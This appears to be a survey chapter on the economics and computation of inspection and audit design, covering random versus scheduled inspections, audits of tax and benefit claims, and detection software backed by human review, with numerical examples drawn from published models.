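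Users must also be able to detect a broken promise. Even a lottery run as promised leaves the stand without an inspector on most days. A user would have to watch for about 200 days to tell an inspection probability of 0.20 from the promised 0.26 with reasonable confidence. Publishing the number of visits would make cuts easier to spot.

*Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one long-lived inspector facing many short-sighted would-be criminals with limited rationality. In this model, an inspector who plans ahead gets the same payoff as one who can commit to an inspection probability.

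However, the inspector's payoff may not reflect what the public wants. Andreozzi (2008), in a working paper with the same title, found that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one. In earlier work on rewarding police officers, Andreozzi argued that stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase violations if the inspector moves first.

Stand B shows how this can happen. Suppose the inspector bears the costs in the table, can commit, and receives a bonus for each catch. Inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time costs about $2.50 a day and catches nobody. If the inspector inspects slightly less than that, the user cheats every day, which costs the inspector about $40 a day before bonuses but produces about one catch every four days. With a bonus above $150, the inspector prefers to inspect less and let the user cheat. Without commitment,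 a $150 bonus would raise the value of a catch to $200 and reduce fraud from 20% to 5%. Whether bonuses for catches help therefore depends on whether the inspector can commit.

An administrator who delegates inspections can avoid this problem by paying for visits instead of catches. She could hire a firm to visit on dates drawn by lottery and pay it for each visit it can prove. The firm then has no reason to stop when everyone obeys, although the administrator must still resist cancelling the contract. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar game between two AI models. It shows that whoever sets both players' rewards can put the equilibrium anywhere, though play may not settle there.

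### Random dates and regular dates

An administrator who keeps her promised inspection rate must still decide how to space the visits. Suppose drivers save $8 a day by parking without a permit, the fine is $45, and an officer visits the lot on one working day in five. If the officer decides each morning by lottery, the expected fine is always $9, so everyone buys a permit. If the officer instead picks one random day each week, drivers who have seen the officer know that the rest of the week is safe. They park without a permit on two days out of five on average, even though the officer makes as many visits as before.

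The daily lottery is *memoryless*, meaning that past visits do not affect the chance of the next one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) builds this property into scheduling software. The program rejects a plan if a statistical test shows that the gaps between visits differ too much from an exponential distribution, the pattern memoryless visits produce.

Surprise matters most when people can tidy up before a visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside checks on AI developers, warns that a predictable schedule gives developers time to curate documents and influence staff. It notes that unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene.

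Other violations, such as an illegal extension to a building, continue until someone finds them. *Playing for time* (2005) models inspections for such violations over a fixed period, with payoffs that depend on how long detection takes. Suppose an authority checks every building at the end of the year and can make one extra visit before then. If that visit is always at midyear, an offender who starts on 1 January or just after the visit has six months before detection.

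If offenders must choose a starting date in advance, the authority can do better by setting the visit date by lottery. The best lottery puts the visit in the first 7.6 months, with later dates more likely than earlier ones. An offender who starts at any time in those months then expects 4.4 months before detection, and one who starts later expects even less. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) counts a violation as deterred when the offender gains less by breaking the law than by obeying it. If the extension earns $1,000 a month and the fine is $5,000, the lottery deters the offender but the fixed date does not.

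This advantage disappears if the offender can wait for the visit and start building the next day. An offender who starts on 1 January gets the time before the visit, and one who waits gets the time after it. The two periods add up to a year, so at least one of these plans gives six months or more on average, however the authority chooses the date. An announced midyear visit gives exactly six months, so a surprise visit does no better against a lasting violation if the offender can see when the only visit has passed.

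Regular visits also provide more up-to-date information. If visits average one a month, the latest visit was on average half a month ago when visits are evenly spaced, but a full month ago when they are memoryless. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, credits Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz with working out the best inspection policy when monitoring affects both incentives and information.

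### The capacity trap

Memoryless schedules also produce long gaps by chance. If the daily probability of a visit is 0.2, about 1% of gaps last at least 20 working days. Users who know the probability can ignore such a gap, but users who are unsure how many inspectors there are may conclude that there are hardly any.

Lukyanov models a firm that faces the same inspector in every period. A *constrained* inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A *functioning* inspector chooses between low and high effort, but even high effort sometimes fails to produce an audit, for example because the inspector cannot access information. The firm doesn't know which type it faces. The inspector doesn't know whether the firm always complies or is *strategic*, meaning that it violates when it gains from doing so. Both sides see whether an audit takes place and what it finds, and a detected violation ends the relationship.

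In the paper's main numerical example, a constrained inspector audits with probability 0.02, while a functioning one audits with probability 0.2 under low effort or 0.8 under high effort. The firm initially considers the two types equally likely. It gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, and an audit detects 90% of violations. If only the current period mattered, a strategic firm would violate when it expected an audit with probability below 1/(0.9 × 5), or about 0.22.

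If functioning inspectors use high effort, the firm initially expects an audit with probability 0.41. A constrained inspector is 4.9 times as likely as a functioning one to miss an audit, so the firm's estimate falls to 0.15 after one miss and 0.05 after two.

A functioning inspector keeps trying its hardest because it expects a strategic firm to violate. But the firm now thinks it probably faces a constrained inspector, although neither type has become less capable. Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak expected enforcement a *capacity trap*. Earlier models had already shown that a lack of findings can weaken deterrence, but in this model it does so even though the functioning inspector keeps up its effort.

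A strategic firm might still comply at 0.15, because detection would cost it all its future opportunities. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium if these conditions hold:

- A functioning inspector audits more often than a constrained one even with low effort, so a missed audit always makes the constrained type more likely.
- The constrained rate is too low to deter a violation in a single period, but the high-effort rate is enough.
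- An extra audit is worth its cost when a violation is certain.
- The inspector does not consider it too likely that the firm always complies.

The required run of missed audits can be long. In the example, 61 are enough if the firm and inspector value next period's payoff half as much as this period's. If they value it 90% as much, the proof uses a run of 575, and at 99% it uses 9,892. The theorem guarantees only that such a run is possible, with a minimum probability of about five in a million at 90%. The trap could begin much sooner and be much more common than these numbers, but the theorem does not show that it is likely.

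The trap need not last either. An audit that finds nothing is strong evidence that the inspector can carry out audits. If such an audit follows the two misses in the example, the expected audit rate under high effort rises from 0.05 to 0.51. The audit also makes the inspector more confident that the firm always complies. After enough such audits, the theorem's conditions no longer hold, so it does not determine what the two sides do next.

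A higher minimum audit rate makes deterrence more robust to missed audits. Suppose the constrained rate in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and the high-effort rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The firm still expects an audit with probability 0.41 at first, but that probability falls to 0.27 instead of 0.15 after one miss, and to 0.18 instead of 0.05 after two. Lukyanov proves that this kind of change always keeps the expected audit rate higher during a run of missed audits, as long as functioning inspectors use high effort.

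The model fits a marketplace that bans dishonest sellers more closely than it fits a car park where drivers pay the fine and return the next day. It also suggests that an administrator with enough inspectors should publish every inspection, including those that find nothing, because a list of fines alone would leave out much of the evidence that the inspectors are active.

### Computing equilibria with several types of offender

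The administrator's problem can be easier to compute when she cannot commit in advance. With commitment, choosing which thresholds to reach at the three stands was a knapsack problem. Without it, she can sort the stands by harm and, starting with the most harmful, bring each one up to its threshold until the budget runs out. The fraud rates then follow from the condition that a visit prevents the same amount of harm at every stand she inspects.

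Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether there is also a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds an equilibrium when offenders can move and differ in what they want. The game is a standard security game, except that there are several types of attacker, who value the targets differently, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. Its equilibrium is called a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium* because the types are hidden.

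Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk showed in *Catcher-Evader Games* that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in a class of games that includes this one. They also gave an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium that performs well in experiments, but nobody has proved that it is always fast. A similar algorithm is provably fast when there is only one type of attacker, even if that attacker can hit several targets at once.

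This reverses the usual pattern. For two-player games given as a full table of payoffs, there is a polynomial-time method for finding the best commitment, but no such method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium. Most security games are far too large to write out as such a table.

Conitzer also cites a 2026 result by ChatGPT-6 Astra, which indicates that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in typical games of this kind. If a game has several equilibria, the defender can then use her strategy from any of them without knowing which one the attacker has in mind.

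Conitzer posed the problem in 2015 and later tried it on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. According to the blog post *More on AI and math*, the model identified some approaches and special cases but did not solve the main problem. The model soon solved another of Conitzer's open problems when the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell prompted it. However, *Even more on AI and math* reports that the security-game problem "resisted solution", and it still appears to be open as of early December 2026.

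## Auditing what users report

A driver who parks without a permit doesn't report it, so an officer has to visit the lot to find out. Someone who cheats on a tax return or benefit claim has to make a false statement, and nobody lies to pay more tax or receive a smaller benefit. The administrator can therefore concentrate audits on statements that lower a person's tax or raise their benefit.

### Tax evasion as a gamble

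The standard model of tax evasion, which Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, does not use this information. The economist Rablen regards the model as little more than an application of Becker's theory. As Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic*, a taxpayer chooses how much income to hide. If the tax office finds the hidden income, the taxpayer pays a penalty rate on it that is higher than the tax rate; otherwise, the taxpayer pays no tax on it.

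Suppose the tax rate is 30% and the penalty rate is 60%. Each hidden dollar gives the taxpayer a benefit d of 30 cents. A taxpayer who is caught repays those 30 cents plus a fine k of another 30 cents. The deterrence threshold is therefore d/(k + d), or 0.5. The same formula applies to a queue-jumper whom an officer sends to the back.

Real audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone evades tax. Risk aversion does not change this prediction. It lowered the threshold at minibus stand B only because the user there had to take the whole gamble or none. A taxpayer can hide as little as a dollar, and with so little at stake only the average gain matters. Risk aversion does limit how much people hide. With the entropic utility used earlier and θ = 0.001 per dollar, a taxpayer would hide about $4,900 at a detection probability of 5%, $1,800 at 25% and nothing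 at 50%.

Sandmo offers several reasons why evasion may be less common than the model suggests. Taxpayers may overestimate their chance of an audit. In most Western countries, employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who hides them is almost certain to get caught. A guilty conscience also adds a cost to the first hidden dollar, which can keep people honest even when evasion would pay. None of this changes the prediction that people who do evade will hide less if detection becomes more likely or the penalty rises. (A later section covers experiments with tax audits.)

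### Checking only the low reports

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, the audit probability is the same whatever the taxpayer reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, lets the probability depend on the report. Two people share a risky income that only one of them can see, and showing it to the other costs money. They agree in advance when to verify the income and how much one will pay the other.

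Suppose a firm sees its own income, but an investor can learn it only through verification. The firm must pay the same amount for every report that isn't verified, because otherwise it would report whichever income required the smallest payment. It will ask for verification only if that lowers its total payment, including the cost of verification. Townsend shows that the best contract without a lottery requires verification only for incomes below a cutoff.

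This resembles ordinary debt, where the firm pays the investor a fixed $100 if it can and otherwise declares bankruptcy, which opens its books to inspection. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where policyholders bear small losses themselves and the insurer checks only large ones.

A tax collector can use a cutoff too. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) reports that Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde found that the best scheme has no random audits when the collector must charge a lump sum. Suppose the tax is $10,000 and the collector can take everything a liar owns. Someone with $30,000 who claims to have nothing risks losing it all, so an audit probability of one-third is enough to deter the lie. But someone with exactly $10,000 loses everything by paying the tax, so only the certainty of an audit deters that person from lying. The collector cannot tell the two apart,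 so she audits everyone who claims to be unable to pay.

### Random audits and refunds

When taxes leave people with something to lose, audits that are sure to happen deter more than necessary. Townsend had already shown that random audits could improve on his cutoff contract. Border and Sobel work out how to design them when the collector can choose the taxes, the audit probabilities and the amount she takes after an audit. They look for schemes that raise a given revenue with as few audits as possible, when nobody can pay more than they own.

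In these schemes, people who report more wealth pay more tax and face fewer audits, and the collector never audits the highest report. Honest people never pay more after an audit than they would have without one, and they often get a refund.

Suppose poor people have $1,000 and rich people have $3,000, and the collector wants an average of $600 from each poor person and $1,500 from each rich one. If the poor pay $600 whether or not she audits them, she must audit people who claim to be poor with probability 0.375 to stop the rich from lying. If she instead charges the poor $857 and refunds all of it when an audit confirms their report, they still pay $600 on average. She then needs an audit probability of only 0.30, because a rich person who lies pays the higher tax and never gets the refund.

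The collector could reduce audits further by paying honest taxpayers a reward on top of the refund. Without a limit on rewards, there may be no best scheme. In one of Border and Sobel's examples, the collector can always do slightly better by offering a larger reward with a smaller probability. They therefore rule out net payments to taxpayers.

Border and Sobel assume that taxpayers are risk-neutral. Mookherjee and Png studied risk-averse taxpayers and a government that wants to redistribute income. They too found that the government should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

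As with parking patrols, it is hard for the collector to stick to an audit policy once everyone is honest, and here an audit may even require her to pay a refund. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, adds that outsiders can hardly check whether she is following a random policy. One remedy is to delegate the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can do as well as with full commitment if it hands them to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals.

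### An audit rate for each claim

Benefit applicants are most tempted to make the false claims that pay the most. The US Supplemental Security Income programme, for example, pays monthly cash only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, and checking every applicant would be expensive. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use this programme to motivate a model in which the administrator commits to an audit probability for each type of claim.

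Each user has a true type that determines the correct payment, but can claim to be any type. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the user then pays a penalty at least as large as the payment received. The user still keeps the payment, so the threshold is d/k, as it is for parking, but d is now the extra payment from lying.

In the simplest case, half the users are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the administrator audits claims of 2 with probability p, a user who is entitled to 1 but claims 2 gains 1 and pays an expected penalty of 4p, so lying stops only when p exceeds 1/4. The administrator never needs to audit claims of 1, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

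An audit costs the administrator 1. Before payments and audit costs, she values a correctly paid low user at 3, a correctly paid high user at 4, and a low user paid as a high one at 0. If everyone tells the truth, her average payoff per user is 2 − p/2. If all the low users lie, it is only p. Her payoff therefore jumps from about 0.25 to about 1.875 as p rises past 1/4.

At a rate of exactly 1/4, low users are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The location model assumed that indifferent users do what the administrator wants. Das and colleagues assume the opposite and judge each policy by its worst equilibrium, so a rate of exactly 1/4 is worth only 0.25. The administrator does better by lowering the rate towards 1/4, as long as it stays above 1/4. No optimum exists, so their algorithm finds a policy as close to the limit as she likes. This matters little in practice, since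 a rate of 0.26 already gives her 1.87.

With more types, the administrator has to consider which lie is most tempting. A false claim is worth its payment minus the expected penalty, whoever makes it. Users entitled to less than the most valuable lie is worth will tell that lie, and users entitled to more will be honest. The administrator therefore only has to choose which types to let lie and which claim to steer them towards. For m types there are about m² combinations, and the algorithm checks them all.

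An administrator who cares only about money should sometimes let users lie. Suppose 100 users of a programme are entitled to $100 each, 300 to $200 and 600 to $300. The penalty for any false claim is $400, and an audit costs $80. To stop all lying, the administrator has to audit slightly more than a quarter of the $200 claims and half of the $300 claims, which costs about $30,000. If she instead audits just over a quarter of the $300 claims and no others, the 100 users entitled to $100 will claim $200. She then spends about $12,000 on audits and $10,000 on overpayments, which saves her about $8,000.

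An administrator who wanted to maximise total welfare would tolerate even more lying, because an overpayment is a loss to her but a gain to the user. In simulations, Das and colleagues find that policies designed for the administrator's payoff generally lead to more audits and fewer lies than those designed for welfare.

The list of policies worth checking does not depend on how many users belong to each type. An administrator who doesn't know these numbers can therefore try the policies over many rounds and gradually favour the ones that work. Das and colleagues prove that her average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, even if the mix of users keeps changing.

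### When there are too few audits

So far the administrator has paid for each audit but could carry out as many as she liked. Now suppose the two-type case has 100 users and she can carry out only 20 audits. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims and she can audit 40% of them, so low users do better to tell the truth. If all the low users lie, there are 100 high claims and she can audit only 20%, so they do better to lie. Either situation can persist because each additional liar lowers the chance that the others are audited.

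Das and colleagues show that with 25 audits or fewer, no policy can rule out the equilibrium in which everyone claims the high type. The administrator should then assume that everyone will do so and use all her audits on high claims, so that she at least collects penalties. With 26 audits, she can promise to check 26% of high claims however many there are. Lying is then not worthwhile even if everyone else lies, so everyone is honest. She carries out only 13 audits, though she needs the capacity for 26 to deter lying.

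When there are more types, the critical number of audits per user is the difference between the two highest payments, divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

Das and colleagues prove that an administrator who pays for each audit and has no cap on audits gains nothing by looking at all the claims before setting the audit rates. This holds if there are so many users that no single one affects the totals, and if penalties do not rise faster than payments in percentage terms.

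Users care only about the audit rates they end up facing, so reacting to claims can remove bad equilibria but cannot create better ones than fixed rates do. In the two-type case, the administrator could promise to audit a quarter of high claims if exactly half the users make one, and to audit everyone otherwise. If users lied en masse, she would audit them all, so honesty would be the only equilibrium and her payoff would be exactly 1.875. But a fixed rate of 0.2501 gives her almost the same payoff without such a threat.

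### When users move first

Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2026), in *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, reverse the order of moves. Users first choose how often to lie, anticipating how the administrator will respond. The administrator knows how often users lie but not who is lying, and audits a claim only if the expected recovery exceeds the cost of the audit. An audited liar receives only the correct benefit and pays a fine.

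Suppose 60 users are entitled to $100 and 40 to $200, the fine is $300, and an audit costs $80. Auditing a false $200 claim saves the administrator $100 and brings in the fine, a gain of $400. She therefore audits $200 claims only if more than 20% of them are false, since $80 is 20% of $400. The users entitled to $100 can together make ten false claims without triggering audits, because ten out of 50 is exactly 20%. Each of them lies with probability 1/6.

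A linear program gives the same answer. If x is the probability that a low user lies, the problem is to

maximise $100 × 60x, subject to $400 × 60x ≤ $80 × (40 + 60x).

The first expression is the total overpayment. Under the constraint, auditing all the $200 claims would recover no more than it cost. With more types, the problem has one variable for each combination of true and reported type, and one constraint for each report. It remains linear, so a computer can solve it quickly.

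The program assumes that a single planner chooses users' lies before any user knows their own type, whereas real users know their types and act in their own interest. Jalota and colleagues prove that no user would want to depart from the planner's solution and that no other equilibrium leads to larger overpayments, so the program gives the administrator's worst case.

The administrator audits no one in any of these equilibria. If she wanted to audit a particular claim, everyone who made it falsely would get caught and would do better by telling the truth. Users therefore lie just rarely enough to make audits unprofitable. When the administrator is indifferent, she does not audit, by assumption.

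Genuine high claims make it easier for other users to get away with false ones. If 90 of the 100 users were entitled to $200, all ten of the others could lie, because only 10% of the claims would be false. If only ten were entitled to $200, the other 90 could make an average of just 2.5 false claims in total.

In general, the probability that a user of type m falsely claims the better-paid type s is at most

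q<sub>s</sub>c / [q<sub>m</sub>(k − c + d)],

where q<sub>s</sub> and q<sub>m</sub> are the shares of users who truly belong to each type, c is the cost of an audit, k is the fine and d is the extra benefit. In the example with 60 low users, this gives the same 1/6.

A second bound limits the total overpayment for any mix of users. Let z be the share of users who lie and D the largest possible gain from a lie. The average overpayment per user is at most Dz. It is also at most c − kz, because otherwise audits would pay for themselves. The first limit rises with z and the second falls, so the average overpayment can be no higher than cD/(k + D), the value at which they meet. In the example, this bound is $20 per user and the actual overpayment is $10. Cheaper audits and higher fines both lower the bound.

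Higher fines reduce lying here, as in the closely related inspection game, because the administrator keeps the fines. If users took the audit rate as given, the administrator would have to audit a quarter of the $200 claims to keep low users indifferent, and low users would still lie with probability 1/6. Jalota and colleagues show that their bounds also hold in equilibria of this kind. The administrator also audits in equilibrium if the cost of an audit varies and only the administrator knows the current cost.

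The model's weak point is that the administrator has to know how likely a claimant is to lie. A claimant usually files only one claim, which does not reveal that probability. An agency could estimate the overall share of false claims from past audits, but in this model it never carries out an audit.

### Budgets and colluding users

The threat of an audit has to be credible even if it is never carried out. Suppose a low user in the example starts lying all the time instead of one time in six. The other users' behaviour still doesn't justify an audit, so the administrator can spend her whole budget on auditing this one person. Lying all the time gains the user an extra 5/6 × $100, or about $83, but each audit costs the liar $400, so an audit probability of 0.21 is enough to remove the gain. The administrator therefore needs a budget for only about a fifth of an audit on average, or $17, whether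 she has a hundred users or a million.

If the administrator can carry out too few audits, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose there are two users and she can carry out only a tenth of an audit on average. Each user would rather lie all the time and risk an audit than lie one time in six. But the administrator targets whoever lies more, so each user wants to lie slightly less often than the other. As they undercut each other, their lying rates fall until one of them would gain by going back to lying all the time.

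Colluding users can overwhelm a small budget. If 30 people agree to always lie, the administrator has to deter all of them at once, which takes about six audits. Jalota and colleagues prove that, with two types, an equilibrium exists if the budget grows in proportion to the largest colluding group. They do not show that she always needs this much. She could concentrate a smaller budget on a few members so that the agreement would leave them worse off, and they might refuse to join.

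Jalota and colleagues also compare the total cost with having no audits at all. With two types, the budget and the remaining overpayments together never cost more than the overpayments would without audits. In the example without collusion, they come to about $1,017, against $6,000 if all 60 low users lied. With more than two types, the result requires a sufficiently large fine. (A later section covers their calculation for transit benefits in Washington.)

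### Repeated allocation without money

Some administrators, such as those at a food bank or a non-profit's computing centre, cannot fine users. They may want to give each item to whoever needs it most, but every user has a reason to exaggerate. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) study a planner who allocates one item in each of many rounds. Users report how much they value the item on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user with the highest report wins. The planner can then audit the winner, and permanently excludes anyone found to have exaggerated.

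A user gains at most 1 from a lie, the value of one item. A user caught lying loses everything they would have won later. A user who expects to gain 0.2 per round and has 1,000 rounds left would lose 200, so an audit probability of 0.5% is enough. With ten rounds left, the user would lose only 2, so the probability has to be 50%. A fixed audit rate is therefore too high at first and too low at the end.

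Dai and colleagues propose auditing a user more often as the user's future winnings shrink. With K users, there is an equilibrium in which the total value lost through bad allocations is at most K², regardless of the number of rounds. The number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Suppose three users win equally often and at least one of them always values the item at 0.5 or more. The loss is then at most 9, and the formula gives about 1,100 audits over 10,000 rounds, or 1,700 over 100,000, plus a few at the start. Guaranteeing the same maximum loss with a fixed rate would require auditing two rounds out of three. However, the fixed-rate guarantee holds in every equilibrium, whereas users might settle on a worse equilibrium under the adaptive rule.

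The planner does not know in advance how often each user should win, so she estimates it from reports that users may have distorted. After each estimate, she asks all users whether it is biased, and keeps estimating if anyone objects. Dai and colleagues prove that users have an incentive to object when they should.

### Reports compared with locations

The models differ in who commits to a strategy, what the administrator can observe, and what her budget limits.

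| Model | Who commits | What the administrator observes | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location model** | Administrator, to a probability for each location | Fraud at the places she inspects | Sum of the inspection probabilities |
| **Border and Sobel** | Collector, to taxes, audit rates and refunds | Reported wealth | No cap, but audits are costly |
| **Das and colleagues** | Administrator, to an audit rate for each claim | All claims | Number of audits, if there is a cap |
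| **Jalota and colleagues** | Users, to how often they lie | All claims and each user's lying rate | Audits she can threaten |
| **Dai and colleagues** | Planner, to an audit rule and exclusion | Reports and past audit results | No cap, but she wants few audits |

The best audit policy is much easier to compute than the best placement of inspectors. In the location model, deterring users at one stand doesn't deter users at another, so the administrator has to choose which thresholds to reach, which makes the problem NP-hard. A benefit claimant can make any claim, like an offender who can move freely between stands, so the most tempting lie determines how often the administrator has to audit every other claim.

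The two benefits models require very different audit budgets. For the programme that pays $100 or $200, the approach of Das and colleagues requires capacity for more than 25 audits per 100 users, while the approach of Jalota and colleagues requires about a fifth of one audit in total, if nobody colludes. The smaller budget works only if the administrator can tell which user has started to lie more often. An agency that sees only identical claims cannot do this, so it should plan for the larger budget.

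## Detection software backed by a few human checks

The audits in the previous section always exposed a lie and never accused an honest person. Marketplaces, hospitals and lenders often use software to pick out suspicious cases, and it misses some lies and flags some honest people. The software typically gives each case a score and flags those above a *detection threshold*. Reviewers then check as many of the flagged cases as they have time for.

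The detection threshold is a setting in the software, while the deterrence threshold is the minimum chance of getting caught that deters a user from fraud. If an inspection catches fraud with probability q, a user who is inspected with probability σ gets caught with probability σq, which must reach the deterrence threshold. With software, q is the chance that it flags a fraud and σ is the chance that a reviewer checks the flag.

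### Lowering the flagging score

Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 honest listings and 100 fraudulent ones a day. Its reviewers can check 200 flags a day, chosen at random, and always recognise fraud. A fraudulent seller gains $30 from a sale, but loses the sale and pays a $45 fine if caught, so the deterrence threshold is 30/75, or 0.40.

| Flagging score | Frauds flagged | Honest listings flagged | Share of flags checked | Chance of getting caught |
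|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 30 | 20 | 100% | 0.30 |
| **90** | 60 | 100 | 100% | 0.60 |
| **80** | 80 | 500 | 34% | 0.28 |
| **70** | 90 | 1,500 | 13% | 0.11 |

Each time the marketplace lowers the cutoff score, the software misses less fraud but flags more honest sellers. Only a cutoff of 90 deters fraud. At 95 the software misses too much fraud, and at 80 or below the reviewers spend most of their time on honest listings.

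The marketplace could save the reviewers' time by punishing every flagged seller automatically. With the cutoff at a score of 80, this would catch 80% of the fraud but punish 500 honest sellers a day. Reviewers could instead start with the highest scores and work down, but sellers who learned where the checks usually stop could keep their listings' scores just below that point.

### Which alerts to check

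Employees of Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times each workday. Software raises more than 30,000 alerts in response, far more than the privacy officers can check. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, ask which alerts the officers should check if employees know the checking policy and choose whose records to open accordingly.

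Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues presented the first game-theoretic model of this problem in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) explains that officers in this model investigate all alerts of one type before they start on the next. An employee who knows the order can snoop in a way that triggers only a low-priority alert.

Yan and colleagues instead randomize the order in which officers check the alert types and cap the number of checks for each type. Suppose officers can make ten checks a day, and each of two alert types produces ten alerts. With a cap of eight, the first type in the order gets eight checks and the second gets two. If the order never changes, an employee can choose the second type, which has only a 20% chance of a check. If the officers toss a coin each morning to set the order, the chance is 50% for both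 types.

Caps of five would also give 50%, but they would leave some checks unused on quiet days. If the first type produced only two alerts, the officers would make seven checks instead of ten. Caps matter most when one type is very common. In the hospital's data, about 183 alerts a day came from employees who shared a surname with the patient, enough to use up all the checks whenever that type came first.

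Finding the best caps is NP-hard even if the order is fixed. Once the caps are fixed, a linear program can find the best lottery over orders, but the number of orders grows quickly, reaching 5,040 with seven alert types. Yan and colleagues therefore start with a few orders, add others that improve the result, and search for good caps by lowering them in steps. In a small test with four alert types, this method came within 1% of the optimum when the steps were small enough.

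Yan and colleagues also tested the method on 28 workdays of hospital records, which averaged about 420 alerts a day across seven types. With 90 checks a day, none of the 50 simulated employees gained by snooping. Always checking the most serious types first did much worse, because employees could predict which alerts the officers would ignore. The researchers chose the employees' gains and penalties themselves, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the figure of 90.

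### Checking what applicants claim

A lender can check individual claims in an application as well as whole applications. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study a lender that scores applicants on their income, a credential and the assets they report. Applicants can raise their income honestly or fake it. They can earn the credential but not forge it, and they can raise their reported assets only by faking them.

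*Strategic classification* is the study of how people respond to a scoring rule they know. In most earlier models, a lender's only defence against a feature people can fake is to give it less weight or ignore it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the lender announce a detection probability p for each such feature and a penalty for faking.

Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant who is just short of the required score, and getting caught costs $1,000. The stakes are then $2,000, because a caught applicant loses the loan and also pays the penalty. Earning the credential costs $600, faking income costs $300 and faking assets costs $200. The lender deters a fake when

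p × stakes ≥ gain from faking.

Faking assets saves $400 compared with earning the credential, so the lender needs p = 0.20 to deter it. Faking income saves $300, which requires p = 0.15. If p is only 0.05 for both, the applicant fakes assets, which costs $200 plus an expected loss of $100. If p is 0.40 for both, either fake costs at least $1,000 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

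Deterrence takes a lower p when the applicant has an honest alternative. If the applicant could not earn the credential, they would gain $800 by faking assets, and deterring them would take p = 0.40. Once deterred, they would get no loan. If faking were also free, the condition would reduce to the deterrence threshold for queue-jumping, d/(k + d).

Audits can also make a feature worth using. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants have enough assets to repay a loan, and the other 60 can easily fake the highest figure on the form. Without audits, the lender can only accept everyone or reject everyone. If audits deter the fakes, the lender can use the reported figure to lend only to the 40.

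These results assume that detection depends on which features an applicant fakes, not on how much they exaggerate each one. If larger lies are easier to detect, applicants may prefer to exaggerate several features slightly.

When applicants differ in how much they gain from faking, each increase in p deters those whose gain is just above the current expected loss. The lender should spend its next hour of checking on the feature where deterring this group is most valuable, which may not be the feature with the biggest lies. This rule gives the best overall plan if the total value of deterring each group falls as the group's gain rises, and if applicants do not switch from one fake to another. The best plan usually leaves some faking, because deterring the last few applicants would take more checking time than it is worth.

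### When applicants can switch to another lie

Suppose each applicant can fake either of two features, and deterring a fake takes a detection probability of 0.5. Protecting only one of the two doesn't deter the applicant, who can fake the other. With a total budget of 1.5, the lender can protect three features, which deters only the applicants whose two features are both among those three.

Suppose the features are income, assets, employment and address. One applicant can fake income or assets, another assets or employment, a third income or employment, and a fourth employment or address. Protecting income, assets and employment deters the first three applicants, while protecting any other three features deters at most two.

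With many features, this is as hard as the *densest k-subgraph* problem, an NP-hard problem equivalent to finding the k people in a social network who have the most friendships among them. Placing inspectors at separate locations was hard because thresholds of different sizes might not fit neatly into the budget. Here every threshold is 0.5, so rounding the numbers does not help.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in much less than exponential time.

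The problem is manageable if there are only a few features to audit. It is also easy if the lender can buy any number of checks at a fixed price. Protecting income then makes protecting assets more worthwhile, because protecting both stops applicants who could fake either. Standard algorithms can use this pattern, but a cap on the number of checks disrupts it because checks on one feature leave fewer for the others. The hardness result applies to a lender that benefits only from deterrence. It is not known whether the problem is still hard when the lender gets full credit for catching fakes.

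### Learning what applicants gain

A lender that does not know how much applicants gain from faking can try different detection probabilities and see how well each one performs. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure the loss from learning as the lender's total shortfall over T applicants relative to the best fixed policy.

If larger gains are progressively rarer and each applicant can fake only one feature, the shortfall grows roughly like √T, where T is the number of applicants. If gains cluster at particular values, the lender's payoff jumps at each cluster, and the lender has to learn which jump is best. The shortfall can then grow like T<sup>2/3</sup>, even with one feature. For a million applicants, ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 10,000 instead of 1,000, in units where 1 is the most that deterring one applicant can be worth.

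The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows, because there are many more combinations to try. With five features, it is about T<sup>6/7</sup>, or 139,000 for a million applicants. The analysis also assumes new applicants each time, so nobody can mislead the lender by holding back at first.

### When checks accuse honest people

Now suppose audits catch a fake with probability p and wrongly accuse an honest applicant with one-tenth of that probability. Once p is high enough to stop the faking, raising it further only leads to more false accusations. If p rises far enough, honest people stop applying.

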